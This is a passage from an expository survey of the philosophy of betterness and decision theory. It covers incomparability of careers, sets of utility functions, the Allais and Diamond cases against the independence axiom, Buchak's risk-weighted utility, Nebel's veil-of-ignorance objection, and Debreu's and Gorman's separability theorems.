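Part of their evidence is an inference people make without hesitation: "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." If the papers could be unranked, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Yet the inference seems valid, and just as valid when "good" is replaced by "funny", "healthy" or an invented adjective.

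Their other main argument uses the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. If the small-improvement argument works for Ben, it should work at any salary, so for any two clarinet careers ten dollars apart, there should be a legal career unranked against both. But somewhere in the series of salaries, there must be two neighbouring clarinet careers where only the better-paid one is good. If the legal career that is supposed to be unranked against both is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career. If it is not good, it is worse than the better-paid one. Either way, it is ranked against one of them.

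A defender of incomparability could say that unranked legal careers exist everywhere except at this boundary, but would need further exceptions at the boundaries for "very good" and "extremely good". The defender could instead deny that a good career is always better than one that isn't good, and would then have to explain why that claim seems obvious.

It may seem true that neither of Ben's careers is better because neither is definitely better. Dorr and colleagues compare the remark that a man with thinning hair is not bald but also not *not* bald, which we understand to mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Similarly, perhaps one of the three relations holds between the careers, but none of them definitely holds. Chang replies that people who disagree about two careers disagree substantively, whereas we can settle a borderline case of baldness by arbitrary choice.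 But it is also vague which careers are good, and people disagree about that just as seriously.

These arguments support the completeness of "at least as good as" in its ordinary meaning, but technical relations can still be incomplete. Dorr and colleagues note that logicians sometimes use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", and in many pairs of propositions neither entails the other. "Definitely at least as good as" is also incomplete, so someone who thinks Ben's comparison is vague still needs a way to represent what is definite about it.

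### A set of utility functions

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, provide one. Their theorem is about preference but applies equally to betterness. Under the other standard axioms and a technical condition on the set of outcomes, there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

L ≽ M if and only if, for every *u* in *U*, the expected value of *u* is at least as great for L as for M.

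So L is better than M when no function in the set puts M higher and at least one puts L higher. If one function puts L higher and another puts M higher, L and M are unranked. When the relation is complete, a single function is enough, which is the ordinary theorem.

Suppose two functions represent how good Ben's possible careers are for him. Function *u* gives more weight to creative freedom and *v* gives more weight to security. Teaching music offers a moderate amount of both.

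| Prospect for Ben | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Clarinet | 80 | 50 |
| Clarinet, slightly better paid | 81 | 51 |
| Law | 50 | 80 |
| Teaching | 60 | 60 |
| Even chance of clarinet or law | 65 | 65 |

Both functions rank the better-paid clarinet career above the original, so it is better. They rank clarinet and law differently, and still do after the pay rise, as in the small-improvement argument. If the rise were large enough to bring the clarinet career's value on *v* above 80, both functions would rank it above law, so it would be better than law.

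The last two rows are more surprising. Neither clarinet nor law is ranked against teaching, yet an even chance of clarinet or law is better than teaching because it scores 65 on both functions. More generally, if *p* is the chance of clarinet, the gamble scores 50 + 30*p* on *u* and 80 − 30*p* on *v*. Both scores exceed teaching's 60 whenever *p* is between one third and two thirds.

How to interpret the set of functions depends on why the careers are unranked. If the comparison is vague, each function is one acceptable way of making "better for Ben" precise. If the careers are incommensurable, the functions together represent which comparisons hold, and no single function could be fully correct. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) instead assigns options intervals of utility rather than single numbers. Versions of Harsanyi's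 theorem also exist for incomplete relations.

### Take the sugar

In *Take the sugar*, Caspar Hare considers someone who has no preference between two items and still has none when either becomes slightly more attractive. He asks what this person should do when she doesn't know which item is where. We can put his question in terms of what is better for Ben.

Someone flips a fair coin to decide which of two boxes will hold a contract for the clarinet career and which will hold a contract for the legal career, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. Ben does not see how the coin lands. He will get the contents of whichever box he picks.

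| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Clarinet | Law |
| Right box | Law and a dollar | Clarinet and a dollar |

Suppose we look only at the chances. The left box gives Ben an even chance of clarinet or law, and the right box gives him an even chance of the same careers with a dollar added to each. The right box therefore seems better, by a widely accepted principle called stochastic dominance: one prospect is better than another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance.

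If the coin landed heads, the right box contains law and a dollar, which is not at least as good as clarinet. If it landed tails, the right box contains clarinet and a dollar, which is not at least as good as law. Ben knows that, however the coin landed, the contents of the right box are not better than those of the left. So it seems choosing the right box cannot be better.

Hare favors the principle based on chances and thinks Ben should take the dollar. Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody and others defend the state-by-state principle. One can support Hare's answer by imagining a third box that contains law on heads and clarinet on tails. The right box is better than the third however the coin lands, because it contains the same career plus a dollar. The third box offers the same chances as the left box. If only the chances matter, those two are equally good, and by transitivity the right box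 is better than the left.

If a prospect is only a set of outcomes with probabilities, the left box and the third box are the same prospect. Someone who thinks the right box is not better has to define prospects by states of nature instead, so that it matters which outcome comes with heads and which with tails. Both of Ben's functions also rank the right box higher, since each gives any career a higher number when it comes with a dollar.

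### Share the sugar

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, to raise a harder problem for incomparability. The principle requires only that if one prospect is better than another, at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as at least one possible outcome of the other. Taking the dollar satisfies this, because clarinet and a dollar is better than clarinet. The conflict appears when two people are involved. The paper's example compares an artist's life with a banker's, but Ben's careers can illustrate the same problem. Suppose his sister Clara could also choose either career, and they are unranked for her too.

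| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ben clarinet, Clara law | Ben law, Clara clarinet |
| Lottery 2 | Both clarinet, slightly better paid | Both law |

Lottery 2 is better for Ben. Both lotteries give him an even chance of each career, but the clarinet career is better paid in Lottery 2. The same is true for Clara. By the principle of personal good, Lottery 2 is better overall.

However, if clarinet and law are unranked for Clara, then an outcome in which both siblings play the clarinet seems unranked against one in which only Ben does. Similar reasoning applies to the other pairs of outcomes, and a slight pay rise should not change the result. So no outcome of Lottery 2 is at least as good as any outcome of Lottery 1, and Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1.

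Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument that the careers were ranked all along. They extend it to whole populations, and to the view that adding a person can produce an outcome that can't be ranked against the original. But they also caution that it seems backwards for principles about lotteries to settle how an artist's life compares with a banker's. The two principles also conflict when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, even if every pair of outcomes can be ranked. In one such case, choosing one option over another raises each possible person's chance of a good life, if she exists, from one third to two thirds, but makes the total good certain to be negative instead of positive.

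They think a defender of incomparability would do best to give up Negative Dominance. This is especially natural if the comparison is vague. If we make it precise by counting the clarinet career as at least as good as law, two better-paid clarinettists are a better outcome than one clarinettist and one lawyer. If we count law as better, two lawyers are a better outcome. Either way, some outcome of Lottery 2 is better than the outcomes of Lottery 1, although it is unsettled which one.

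Giving up Negative Dominance also means giving up the stronger state-by-state principle, and with it Schoenfield's and Doody's approach to the boxes. Anyone who represents betterness by a set of functions may have to do so, because the even chance of clarinet or law was better than teaching even though neither career was at least as good as teaching. Lederman proves that no relation that is incomplete over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes can satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and rejects independence.

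## Does goodness obey the independence axiom?

Giving up independence, as Lederman's theory does, loses more of expected utility theory than giving up completeness does. If only completeness fails, a set of expectational functions can still represent betterness. But without independence, there may be no expectational function that represents even a complete and transitive ranking. For example, we could rank prospects by their average utility minus a penalty for how widely the utilities vary. That ranking is transitive, complete and continuous, but no expectational function represents it.

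Independence lets us value a prospect by adding up what each outcome contributes, which is its utility multiplied by its probability, whatever else might have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, call this property "separability". To compare two options, we need only consider the states of the world in which they lead to different outcomes. Savage's version of independence is called the "sure-thing principle".

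McCarthy's argument for independence assumed that the value of what happens if a coin lands heads does not depend on what would have happened if it had landed tails. The economist Paul Samuelson defended this assumption in 1952 by arguing that a coin cannot land both ways. Broome thought this created at least a presumption in favour of the axiom. He asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

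Bradley and Stefánsson think this defence confuses separability with "ethical actualism", the view that only what actually happens matters. Ethical actualism does not imply separability. Someone can agree that twenty healthy years are equally good for a patient whatever else might have happened to him, and still think a prospect is worse when its possible outcomes differ greatly. A prospect includes both the heads result and the tails result, so its value before the toss might depend on the two together. Samuelson's argument does not rule this out.

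### The Allais case

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953, using money prizes. The same structure works with healthy years of life. Suppose one of a hundred equally likely tickets determines how a treatment turns out. The table gives the number of healthy years the patient will have, where 0 means he stays seriously ill for the rest of his life.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
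|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Treatment B | 0 | 22 | 20 |
| Treatment C | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Treatment D | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Many people would judge A better than B, because A guarantees 20 healthy years and two more do not seem worth even a small risk of having none. They would also judge D better than C, because both will probably give no healthy years, and a 33% chance of 22 years seems better than a 34% chance of 20. Bradley and Stefánsson report that people tend to choose this way in experiments with money.

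No utility function fits both judgements. If we multiply the expected utilities by 100 and cancel what the two treatments in each pair have in common, we get:

- A is better than B only if 34u(20) > u(0) + 33u(22).
- D is better than C only if u(0) + 33u(22) > 34u(20).

Judging that A is better than B and that D is better than C breaks the independence axiom. Caution alone is compatible with the axiom. If the two extra years add very little to the patient's good, A is better than B and C is better than D. If they add enough, B is better than A and D is better than C.

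Suppose a nurse looks at the ticket and says only that its number is 34 or lower. A and C now both offer twenty years for certain, while B and D both offer 33 chances in 34 of 22 years and one chance of none. Given this news, C is better than D if and only if A is better than B. If the number is above 34, the treatments in each pair lead to the same result. Someone who makes the Allais judgements must therefore accept one of two odd conclusions. If twenty years for certain is better than the gamble, then C is better than D on a low ticket and just as good on a high one, yet D was better before the draw. If the gamble is better, then B is better than A on a low ticket and just as good on a high one, yet A was better before the draw.

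Savage thought the Allais preferences were an error of judgement. Others defend them by appealing to regret. A patient who draws ticket 1 after choosing B knows that he could have had twenty healthy years for certain. If he draws it after choosing D, he can tell himself that C would probably have failed too. If regret makes his illness worse under B, then B and D lead to different outcomes on ticket 1, and there is no contradiction.

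If each healthy year is worth one point, D has an expected utility of 7.26 and C has 6.8, so D is better. Without regret, B has 20.46 and A has 20. Regret arises on only one ticket in a hundred, so it would have to be worse than losing 46 healthy years to make B worse than A, which is hard to believe. But if the patient would be very old by then and the two extra years together add only 0.7 of a point, regret as bad as losing a little over three healthy years would be enough.

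We can also remove the regret from the example. Suppose the patient never learns what the alternatives were, or suppose that ticket 1 means he dies under the anaesthetic. Someone who still thinks A is better than B, and D better than C, must either find another difference between the outcomes or give up independence for individual betterness.

### Diamond's coin

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised a different objection, about general betterness. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to it. Whoever doesn't get it will die. The hospital can give the kidney to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

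| | Ann, if heads | Bob, if heads | Ann, if tails | Bob, if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ann | lives | dies | lives | dies |
| Toss a coin | lives | dies | dies | lives |

Suppose we can save Ann or Bob but not both, and we can either choose Ann or toss a fair coin to decide. The outcome in which Ann lives seems exactly as good as the one in which Bob lives. We can treat choosing Ann as an even chance of "Ann lives" or "Ann lives". If we replace one of these with the equally good "Bob lives", we get the coin toss, so independence implies that the two options are equally good. Yet many people think the toss is better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

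The objection doesn't depend on the two outcomes being exactly equal. If Ann's survival would be slightly better, tossing the coin could still seem better than giving the kidney to Ann and better than giving it to Bob. But the average of two numbers can never be higher than both.

The toss is worse for Ann than the direct gift and better for Bob, as expected utility theory would lead us to expect. Someone could therefore accept independence for individual betterness and reject it for general betterness. According to Broome, McCarthy accepts Diamond's objection and no longer assumes that general betterness conforms to expected utility theory. (He and others then disagree about whether to judge prospects by each person's chances or by the final distribution.)

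### Unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome replies to Diamond that unfairness is itself a harm, so a full description of the outcome must include it. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that his theory of fairness concerns people's claims to a good, and that its only principle for equally strong claims is to treat them equally. Ann and Bob have equal claims. The hospital cannot give half a kidney to each, but it can give each an equal chance. If it gives the kidney directly to Ann, Bob gets neither the kidney nor a chance at it, though his claim is as strong as hers.

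On this description, heads leads to a different outcome under each option. With the toss, Ann lives after a fair procedure. With the direct gift, she lives and Bob has suffered an unfairness. Suppose that saving either patient fairly has a utility of 1 and that the unfairness lowers this by 0.1. The direct gift then has an expected utility of 0.9 and the toss 1, so the toss is better and independence still holds. The argument that the two are equally good fails at the step where we replaced "Ann lives" with "Bob lives", because saving Ann unfairly is not as good as saving Bob fairly.

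One could object that Bob dies in both of the heads outcomes and may never learn how the hospital decided, so if unfairness harms him, he need not experience the harm. Someone who thinks wellbeing depends only on a person's experiences would have to say that the unfairness is bad overall but not bad for Bob. Independence would still hold, but the principle of personal good might not, because two outcomes could be equally good for everyone and still differ in value.

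This reply is also in tension with Samuelson's argument. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, to say that Bob had a chance seems to mean that the coin could have landed the other way and he would then have lived. Broome could answer that the toss really happened, so it is part of the history of the world. But the toss matters only because of what else could have happened. Tossing a coin with heads on both sides would be no fairer than giving the kidney to Ann. The reply to Diamond therefore makes the value of what happens depend partly on what could have happened, which Broome's rhetorical question seemed to rule out.

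Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to include these possibilities in the theory explicitly. They start from the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability of an option A is

Des(A) = Des(w₁) × Prob(w₁ given A) + Des(w₂) × Prob(w₂ given A) + …,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the possible ways the world could be. They then add propositions about what would have happened under other conditions. For example, "Ann gets the kidney, and Bob would have got it if the coin had landed tails" can have a different desirability from "Ann gets the kidney, and would have got it however the coin landed". Their theory can represent both the Allais and the Diamond preferences as maximising desirability. They prove that desirability takes the form of a standard expected utility exactly when separability and ethical actualism both hold. They consider these unreasonable constraints on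 a person's attitudes, and conclude that rationality does not require people to maximise expected utility.

Applied to goodness, their theory has much in common with Broome's reply. Both can imply that it is worse for Bob to die without having had a chance. Broome includes the missing chance in the outcome and keeps the axiom, while Bradley and Stefánsson describe outcomes more narrowly and reject the axiom. In the kidney case, they therefore disagree mostly about how to describe the same judgement.

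Broome's approach has its own drawback. The axioms in their usual form apply to every prospect, including one that is certain to lead to "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss". But if Ann is certain to get it, the toss isn't fair. The more an outcome's description includes about the alternatives, the more of these impossible prospects we have to rank. We can still ask how good such an outcome would be, but we can't test our answer on a real choice.

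### When are two outcomes different?

If we can answer Diamond's objection by redescribing outcomes, it seems we could explain away every apparent violation of independence in the same way, and the axiom would exclude nothing. In the Allais case, for example, a defender of independence could insist that "no healthy years under treatment B" and "no healthy years under treatment D" are different outcomes with different values. This would remove the contradiction without any mention of regret.

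Broome raised this problem himself, about preferences. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem to form a cycle. But Maurice says that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, and not if he could have gone to Rome. Staying at home then counts as two different outcomes, so there are four outcomes in total and no cycle. Someone without such a reason could still make the same distinction, and then even transitivity would not constrain anyone's preferences.

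Broome answers that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. If it is irrational to care whether one looks like a coward, Maurice's choices involve only three outcomes, and his preferences are inconsistent. Alternatively, we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we like and add that rationality requires indifference between some of them. Either way, we must judge which differences matter before we can apply the axioms.

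For goodness, the corresponding rule is to distinguish outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes one better. The rule allows Broome's answer to Diamond, since Bob has a reasonable complaint if the hospital never considers him. It also allows us to count a patient's regret, because regret is painful. It excludes a distinction that depends only on the letter we gave a treatment. The case of the Allais patient who dies under the anaesthetic is harder. To distinguish his death under B from his death under D, we would have to say what makes one of them worse, and the tickets he did not draw seem a poor reason. If there is no other reason, we cannot use redescription to make the Allais judgements consistent with independence in this version of the case, so we must reject either one of the judgements or independence.

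Broome also used this point against "moderate Humeanism", the view that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another. In "Can a Humean be moderate?", a chapter of *Ethics out of Economics*, he argues that a moderate Humean cannot accept a limit on how we distinguish outcomes, because every such limit implies that some particular preference is irrational in itself. But without a limit, consistency rules out none of the preferences that could show up in a person's choices, so the moderate view becomes the extreme view that any pattern of choice is rational.

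A moderate Humean can reply that decision theory always begins with a description of the outcomes that is meant to include everything the agent cares about, so Maurice's list of three outcomes and his list of four can't both be correct. If he doesn't care about looking like a coward, the shorter list is right and his preferences are inconsistent. If he does care, the longer list is right and they are consistent. The choice between the lists comes before the axioms and needs its own theory. Moderate Humeanism concerns preferences among outcomes already described, so a Humean can accept limits on how they are described.

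This reply identifies a gap in Broome's argument but is incomplete. It works only if we can find out what Maurice cares about without just inferring it from the preferences we are trying to test. It also leaves open whether the theory of description would itself have to treat some concerns as irrational.

Someone who applies the axioms to goodness need not take a side in this dispute, because she is making claims about what is good and has no reason to treat every concern as equally legitimate. But she cannot present independence as a purely formal constraint that people should accept whatever their ethical view. Two people who accept the axiom can disagree about whether the kidney case violates it if they disagree about whether unfairness is bad.

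### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects independence for a reason that has nothing to do with regret or fairness. Buchak defends "risk-weighted expected utility", a theory on which a rational person may give extra weight to the worse possible outcomes of a prospect. To state it, we list the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The value of the prospect is

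u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

To calculate a prospect's value, we start with the utility of its worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², it gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. An even chance of utility 1 or 0 then has a value of 0 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, while its expected utility is 0.5.

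Expected utility theory already allows some caution: ten healthy years for certain can be better than an even chance of twenty or none, because the second ten years may add less utility than the first ten. Buchak's formula also lets a person be cautious about utility itself, after we have accounted for how much each outcome matters.

The function r(p) = p² allows the Allais judgements, again with one point for each healthy year:

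- A has a value of 20, and B has 0.99² × 20 + 0.33² × 2, which is about 19.82.
- C has a value of 0.34² × 20, about 2.31, and D has 0.33² × 22, about 2.40.

Going from a 99% chance to certainty counts for about three times as much as going from 33% to 34%, so the extra percentage point is worth keeping in A but not in C. This explanation doesn't depend on regret or on redescribing the outcomes.

A practical drawback of the theory is that we can't simplify a prospect by replacing part of it with something equally good, as we did with Ann's knee injection. By this measure, a certain 0.25 is as good as an even chance of 1 or 0. Suppose we toss a coin that gives 1 on heads and 0.25 on tails. The value of this prospect is 0.25 + 0.5² × 0.75 = 0.4375. If we replace the 0.25 with the equally good gamble, the total chance of getting 1 becomes 75%, and the value rises to 0.75² = 0.5625. The philosopher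 Rachael Briggs has argued that people who follow Buchak's theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions, and Richard Pettigrew has argued that expected utility theory can represent their preferences after all. Buchak rejects both arguments as objections to her main claims, but she accepts that they show some drawbacks.

### Could general betterness be risk-weighted?

Buchak's theory is about individuals, who can reasonably differ in how much risk they accept. General betterness does not belong to any one individual, so it is unclear what would determine its risk function r. We could average people's attitudes to risk or choose the most cautious reasonable one, but either choice would need an ethical argument.

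Risk weights would not help with Diamond's case either. If saving Ann and saving Bob are equally good outcomes, the coin toss has the same value as each of them, whatever r is. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the risk-weighted value of a lottery can never exceed the value of its best prize. Someone who rejects independence because the toss seems fairer therefore needs another theory, or has to include the fairness in the outcome as Broome does, and then she no longer needs to reject the axiom.

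Suppose we use risk weights for general betterness but ordinary expected utility for each person. Policy 1 gives each of two people a utility of 10 for certain. Policy 2 gives both of them 21 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Policy 2 is better for each person, with an expected utility of 10.5. If we measure an outcome by the total of the two utilities and weight probabilities by r(p) = p², Policy 1 has a general value of 20, while Policy 2 has 0.25 × 42 = 10.5. General betterness then favours the policy that is worse for everyone, contrary to the principle of personal good.

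Applying risk weights to individuals as well removes that conflict, because Policy 2 is then worth only 5.25 to each person. But Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, proves that any theory that rejects the sure-thing principle for individuals still faces another conflict. We can construct this conflict from the Allais treatments. A single ticket determines what happens to two patients, Cat and Dan.

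| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Cat 20, Dan 0 | Cat 20, Dan 22 | Cat 20, Dan 0 |
| Plan 2 | Cat 0, Dan 20 | Cat 22, Dan 20 | Cat 20, Dan 0 |

For Cat, Plan 1 is treatment A and Plan 2 is treatment B. For Dan, Plan 1 is treatment D and Plan 2 is treatment C. If the Allais judgements are correct, Plan 1 is better for both patients, so by the principle of personal good it is better overall. But on tickets 1 to 34 the plans differ only in which patient gets which number of healthy years, and on the other tickets they produce the same result. If it doesn't matter which of the two patients gets the longer life, the plans lead to equally good outcomes on every ticket, so it is hard to see how Plan 1 could be better.

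So someone who accepts the Allais judgements must reject at least one of three attractive principles: the principle of personal good, impartiality between Cat and Dan, or the principle that prospects are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state. Anyone who accepts Diamond's objection without redescribing the outcomes already rejects the third. In the kidney case she can explain why, because only one option gives Bob a chance. But it is less clear how she would explain it here, since both plans leave Dan with far worse prospects than Cat.

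Buchak uses risk weights to derive a view about distribution. She imagines an observer behind a "veil of ignorance", who thinks she is equally likely to be anyone. Harsanyi had used such an observer to argue for utilitarianism. Buchak's observer is as cautious as is reasonable, so she gives extra weight to the possibility of being one of the worse-off people. The result is rank-weighted utilitarianism, on which a person's wellbeing counts for more the lower she ranks in the distribution. With two people and r(p) = p², the worse-off person's wellbeing has a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person's 1/4.

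Nebel asks how this observer would rank policies whose results are uncertain. The observer would consider four equally likely possibilities: being Cat if the coin lands heads, being Dan if it lands heads, and the same two for tails. Their weights, from best to worst, are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. The table uses Nebel's numbers for wellbeing.

| | Heads | Tails | Value to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
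| Policy X | Cat 32, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 24 | 30 |
| Policy Y | Cat 24, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 32 | 30 |
| Policy Z | Cat 52, Dan 24 | Cat 24, Dan 52 | 31 |

The observer ranks Z highest. But by the rank-weighted measure, X has a value of 32 and Z has a value of 31 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so X is certain to produce the better distribution. Y is also better than Z for both people, since its risk-weighted value for each is 32, compared with 31 for Z. The observer's ranking therefore conflicts with both state-by-state reasoning and the principle of personal good.

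Both conflicts are awkward for Buchak. Her theory of individual choice respects state-by-state dominance, and she uses the veil because she thinks a policy should be justifiable to each person. Z would be hard to justify to Cat and Dan when Y is better for both. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* criticises an earlier assumption in her argument, that the parties to a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

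Nebel objects to the argument from the veil, and he suggests that defenders of risk-weighted utility or rank-weighted utilitarianism should do without it. He does not claim to have refuted either theory. Its defenders could give extra weight to the worse off for some other reason and use ordinary expected utility for individuals. Plan 2 would then be better for Cat and Plan 1 better for Dan. But if they also keep the Allais judgements for individuals, they still have to explain how Plan 1 can be better for both patients when the ticket can only change which of them gets which number of years.

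## When is the good of a population the sum of separate contributions from its members?

Under independence, we ignore what two prospects have in common when we compare them. We can ask whether something similar holds for people, even when nothing is uncertain. If a choice affects only Ann and Bob, can it matter how well off Cat is?

Broome describes an outcome by listing each person's wellbeing. In the distribution (4, 4, 1), Ann and Bob each have 4 and Cat has 1. Broome assumes that the same people exist in every outcome and that the numbers are comparable, so that 4 is the same level of wellbeing for Ann as for Bob. General betterness is then a ranking of these distributions.

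### Separable groups

A group is separable if the ranking of the ways its members could fare doesn't depend on how everyone else fares. Let *a* and *b* be two ways the group could fare, and *r* and *s* two ways everyone else could fare. The group is separable when, for every choice of *a*, *b*, *r* and *s*, (*a*, *r*) is better than (*b*, *r*) if and only if (*a*, *s*) is better than (*b*, *s*). General betterness is strongly separable if every group is separable.

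We could value a distribution by multiplying the wellbeings of each pair of people and adding the products, or by adding the square roots of everyone's wellbeing.

| Ann, Bob | Cat | Sum of pairwise products | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1 | 24 | 5 |
| 1, 9 | 1 | 19 | 5 |
| 4, 4 | 10 | 96 | 7.16 |
| 1, 9 | 10 | 109 | 7.16 |

If the good of the population is the sum of the pairwise products of its members' wellbeing, it equals Ann's wellbeing times Bob's, plus Cat's wellbeing times the total of theirs. That total therefore counts for more when Cat is better off. It is better for Ann and Bob to have (4, 4) when Cat has less than 3.5, such as 1, and (1, 9) when she has more, such as 10. If the good is instead the sum of the square roots of each person's wellbeing, Ann and Bob contribute 4 under either distribution, so the two are equally good whatever Cat has.

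If everyone's wellbeing is positive, each person on her own is separable under both formulas, because raising one person's wellbeing without lowering anyone else's is always an improvement. Strong separability is much more demanding because it also covers trade-offs within groups.

### From separability to a sum

Gerard Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, proved in 1960 that strong separability leads to addition. His theorem requires the following:

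- The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity here means that if one distribution is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in people's wellbeing.
- Each person's wellbeing can vary without gaps, and every combination of individual levels is possible.
- At least three people's wellbeing makes a difference to the ranking.

Under these conditions, the ranking is strongly separable if and only if some function of the form

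v(w₁, …, wₙ) = v₁(w₁) + v₂(w₂) + … + vₙ(wₙ)

represents it. The terms are unique except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a constant to each.

Additive separability is a property of a ranking, and different formulas can represent the same ranking equally well. For example, multiplying everyone's wellbeing together gives an additively separable ranking if all the levels are positive, because taking the logarithm of the product preserves the order and turns the product into a sum.

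We can find the terms of the sum by using Bob's wellbeing to measure Ann's. Under the square-root ranking, with Ann's level first, (1, 0) ties with (0, 1), (4, 0) ties with (1, 1), and (9, 0) ties with (4, 1). So raising Ann from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4, or from 4 to 9 makes up for the same loss to Bob, from 1 to 0. These steps must contribute equally, so we can give Ann's levels of 0, 1, 4 and 9 the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Strong separability ensures that the steps are still equal if we use Cat's wellbeing to measure them instead.

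With only two people, there is no third person to provide this check. Suppose we rank distributions between Ann and Bob by three times the worse-off person's wellbeing plus the better-off person's, which is the two-person version of rank-weighted utilitarianism. Each person is separable, so the ranking is strongly separable. But (3, 5) ties with (2, 8), and (2, 1) ties with (0, 5). If the ranking were additive, we could write each tie as an equation, add the two equations and cancel the common terms, and (3, 1) would tie with (0, 8). But (3, 1) scores 6 and (0, 8) scores 8, so the ranking is not additive.

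We can establish strong separability without checking every group. The economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that if two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, several other groups are separable too, including their union, their intersection, and the group of people who belong to exactly one of them. If Ann and Bob are separable as a pair, and so are Bob and Cat, then Ann and Cat are too. So in a line of a million people, it is enough to check each pair of neighbours.

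Gorman's result requires the strict form of separability defined above. Under a looser definition, other people's wellbeing could turn an improvement into a tie, though never into a change for the worse. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the result fails under the looser definition.

### Impossible combinations

*The Separability Theorems* (2017), a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, warns that the published proofs rest on the "rectangular field assumption", which may be objectionable in some contexts. Under this assumption, every combination of individual fates is possible. If we plot Ann's possible levels along one axis and Bob's along another, the possible distributions must fill the whole rectangle.

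The assumption that any fate for one person can be combined with any fate for another can fail when one person's fate involves the other's. Two runners cannot both win the same race. If Ann gets the only kidney after a fair toss against Bob, Bob cannot get it too. The assumption is easier to defend for levels of wellbeing, because there may be many ways to reach the same level. Ann may be devoted to her daughter, but perhaps some other good could make her life go well even if her daughter's went badly. It is less obvious that this holds for every pair of levels, however far apart, as the assumption requires.

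The theorem can fail when some combinations are missing, even if the remaining ones are connected. Mathematicians and economists often supposed otherwise, but Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets*, gives a counterexample. It includes only certain combinations for three people, and these form three adjoining blocks. In one block, Ann has at most 0 while Bob and Cat can each have up to 9. In another, Ann can have up to 18 while Bob and Cat have at most 0. The third block joins these two.

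Suppose we rank the distributions by total wellbeing, except that in the block where Bob and Cat do well, any wellbeing above a total of 9 counts for half. Then (−1, 8, 8), whose total of 15 counts as 12, ties with (16, −2, −2), whose total is 12. This ranking meets all the usual conditions for an additive representation apart from the missing combinations. But no additive function represents it, because comparisons inside the blocks force any such function to follow the total, which would put (−1, 8, 8) above (16, −2, −2). The ranking still satisfies separability, because nobody has the same level in a distribution with a total above 9 in one block as in a distribution with a total above 9 in the other.

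Some restrictions are less damaging. Wakker shows that the additive theory essentially still works if we consider only distributions in which Ann is at least as well off as Bob and Bob is at least as well off as Cat, provided we exclude the highest and lowest possible distributions.

### A separable ranking without a value function

The leximin ranking, which starts with the worst-off person and moves up only to break ties, is strongly separable. We can compare two distributions by crossing out, one for one, any levels that appear in both. The distribution with the lowest remaining level is worse. For (4, 4, 1) and (1, 9, 1), we cross out Cat's 1 from each, which leaves 4 and 4 against 1 and 9, so (4, 4, 1) is better. The levels of any group that fares the same in both distributions cancel in this way, whatever they are, so they don't affect the ranking.

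But leximin is not continuous. Leximin ranks (4, 4) above (3.999, 1,000,000), and still does if we replace 3.999 with any other number below 4. Once Ann reaches 4, the order reverses.

No value function can represent leximin, even for two people. For every level *x*, (*x*, *x* + 1) is better than (*x*, *x*), so a value function would have to leave a gap between their values. If *y* is higher than *x*, (*y*, *y*) is better than (*x*, *x* + 1), so the gaps for different levels cannot overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number *x*, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

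### Priority and equality

Both the pairwise products and the square roots favour equality. They satisfy the Pigou–Dalton condition, which says that moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the total stays the same and the two do not change places, as in the move from (5, 3) to (4, 4). Among views that satisfy this condition, treat people impartially and count every gain as an improvement, Broome classes the strongly separable ones as prioritarian and the rest as egalitarian, though he prefers to call the rest "nonprioritarian". Utilitarianism is strongly separable but gives equality no value, so it is neither prioritarian nor egalitarian.

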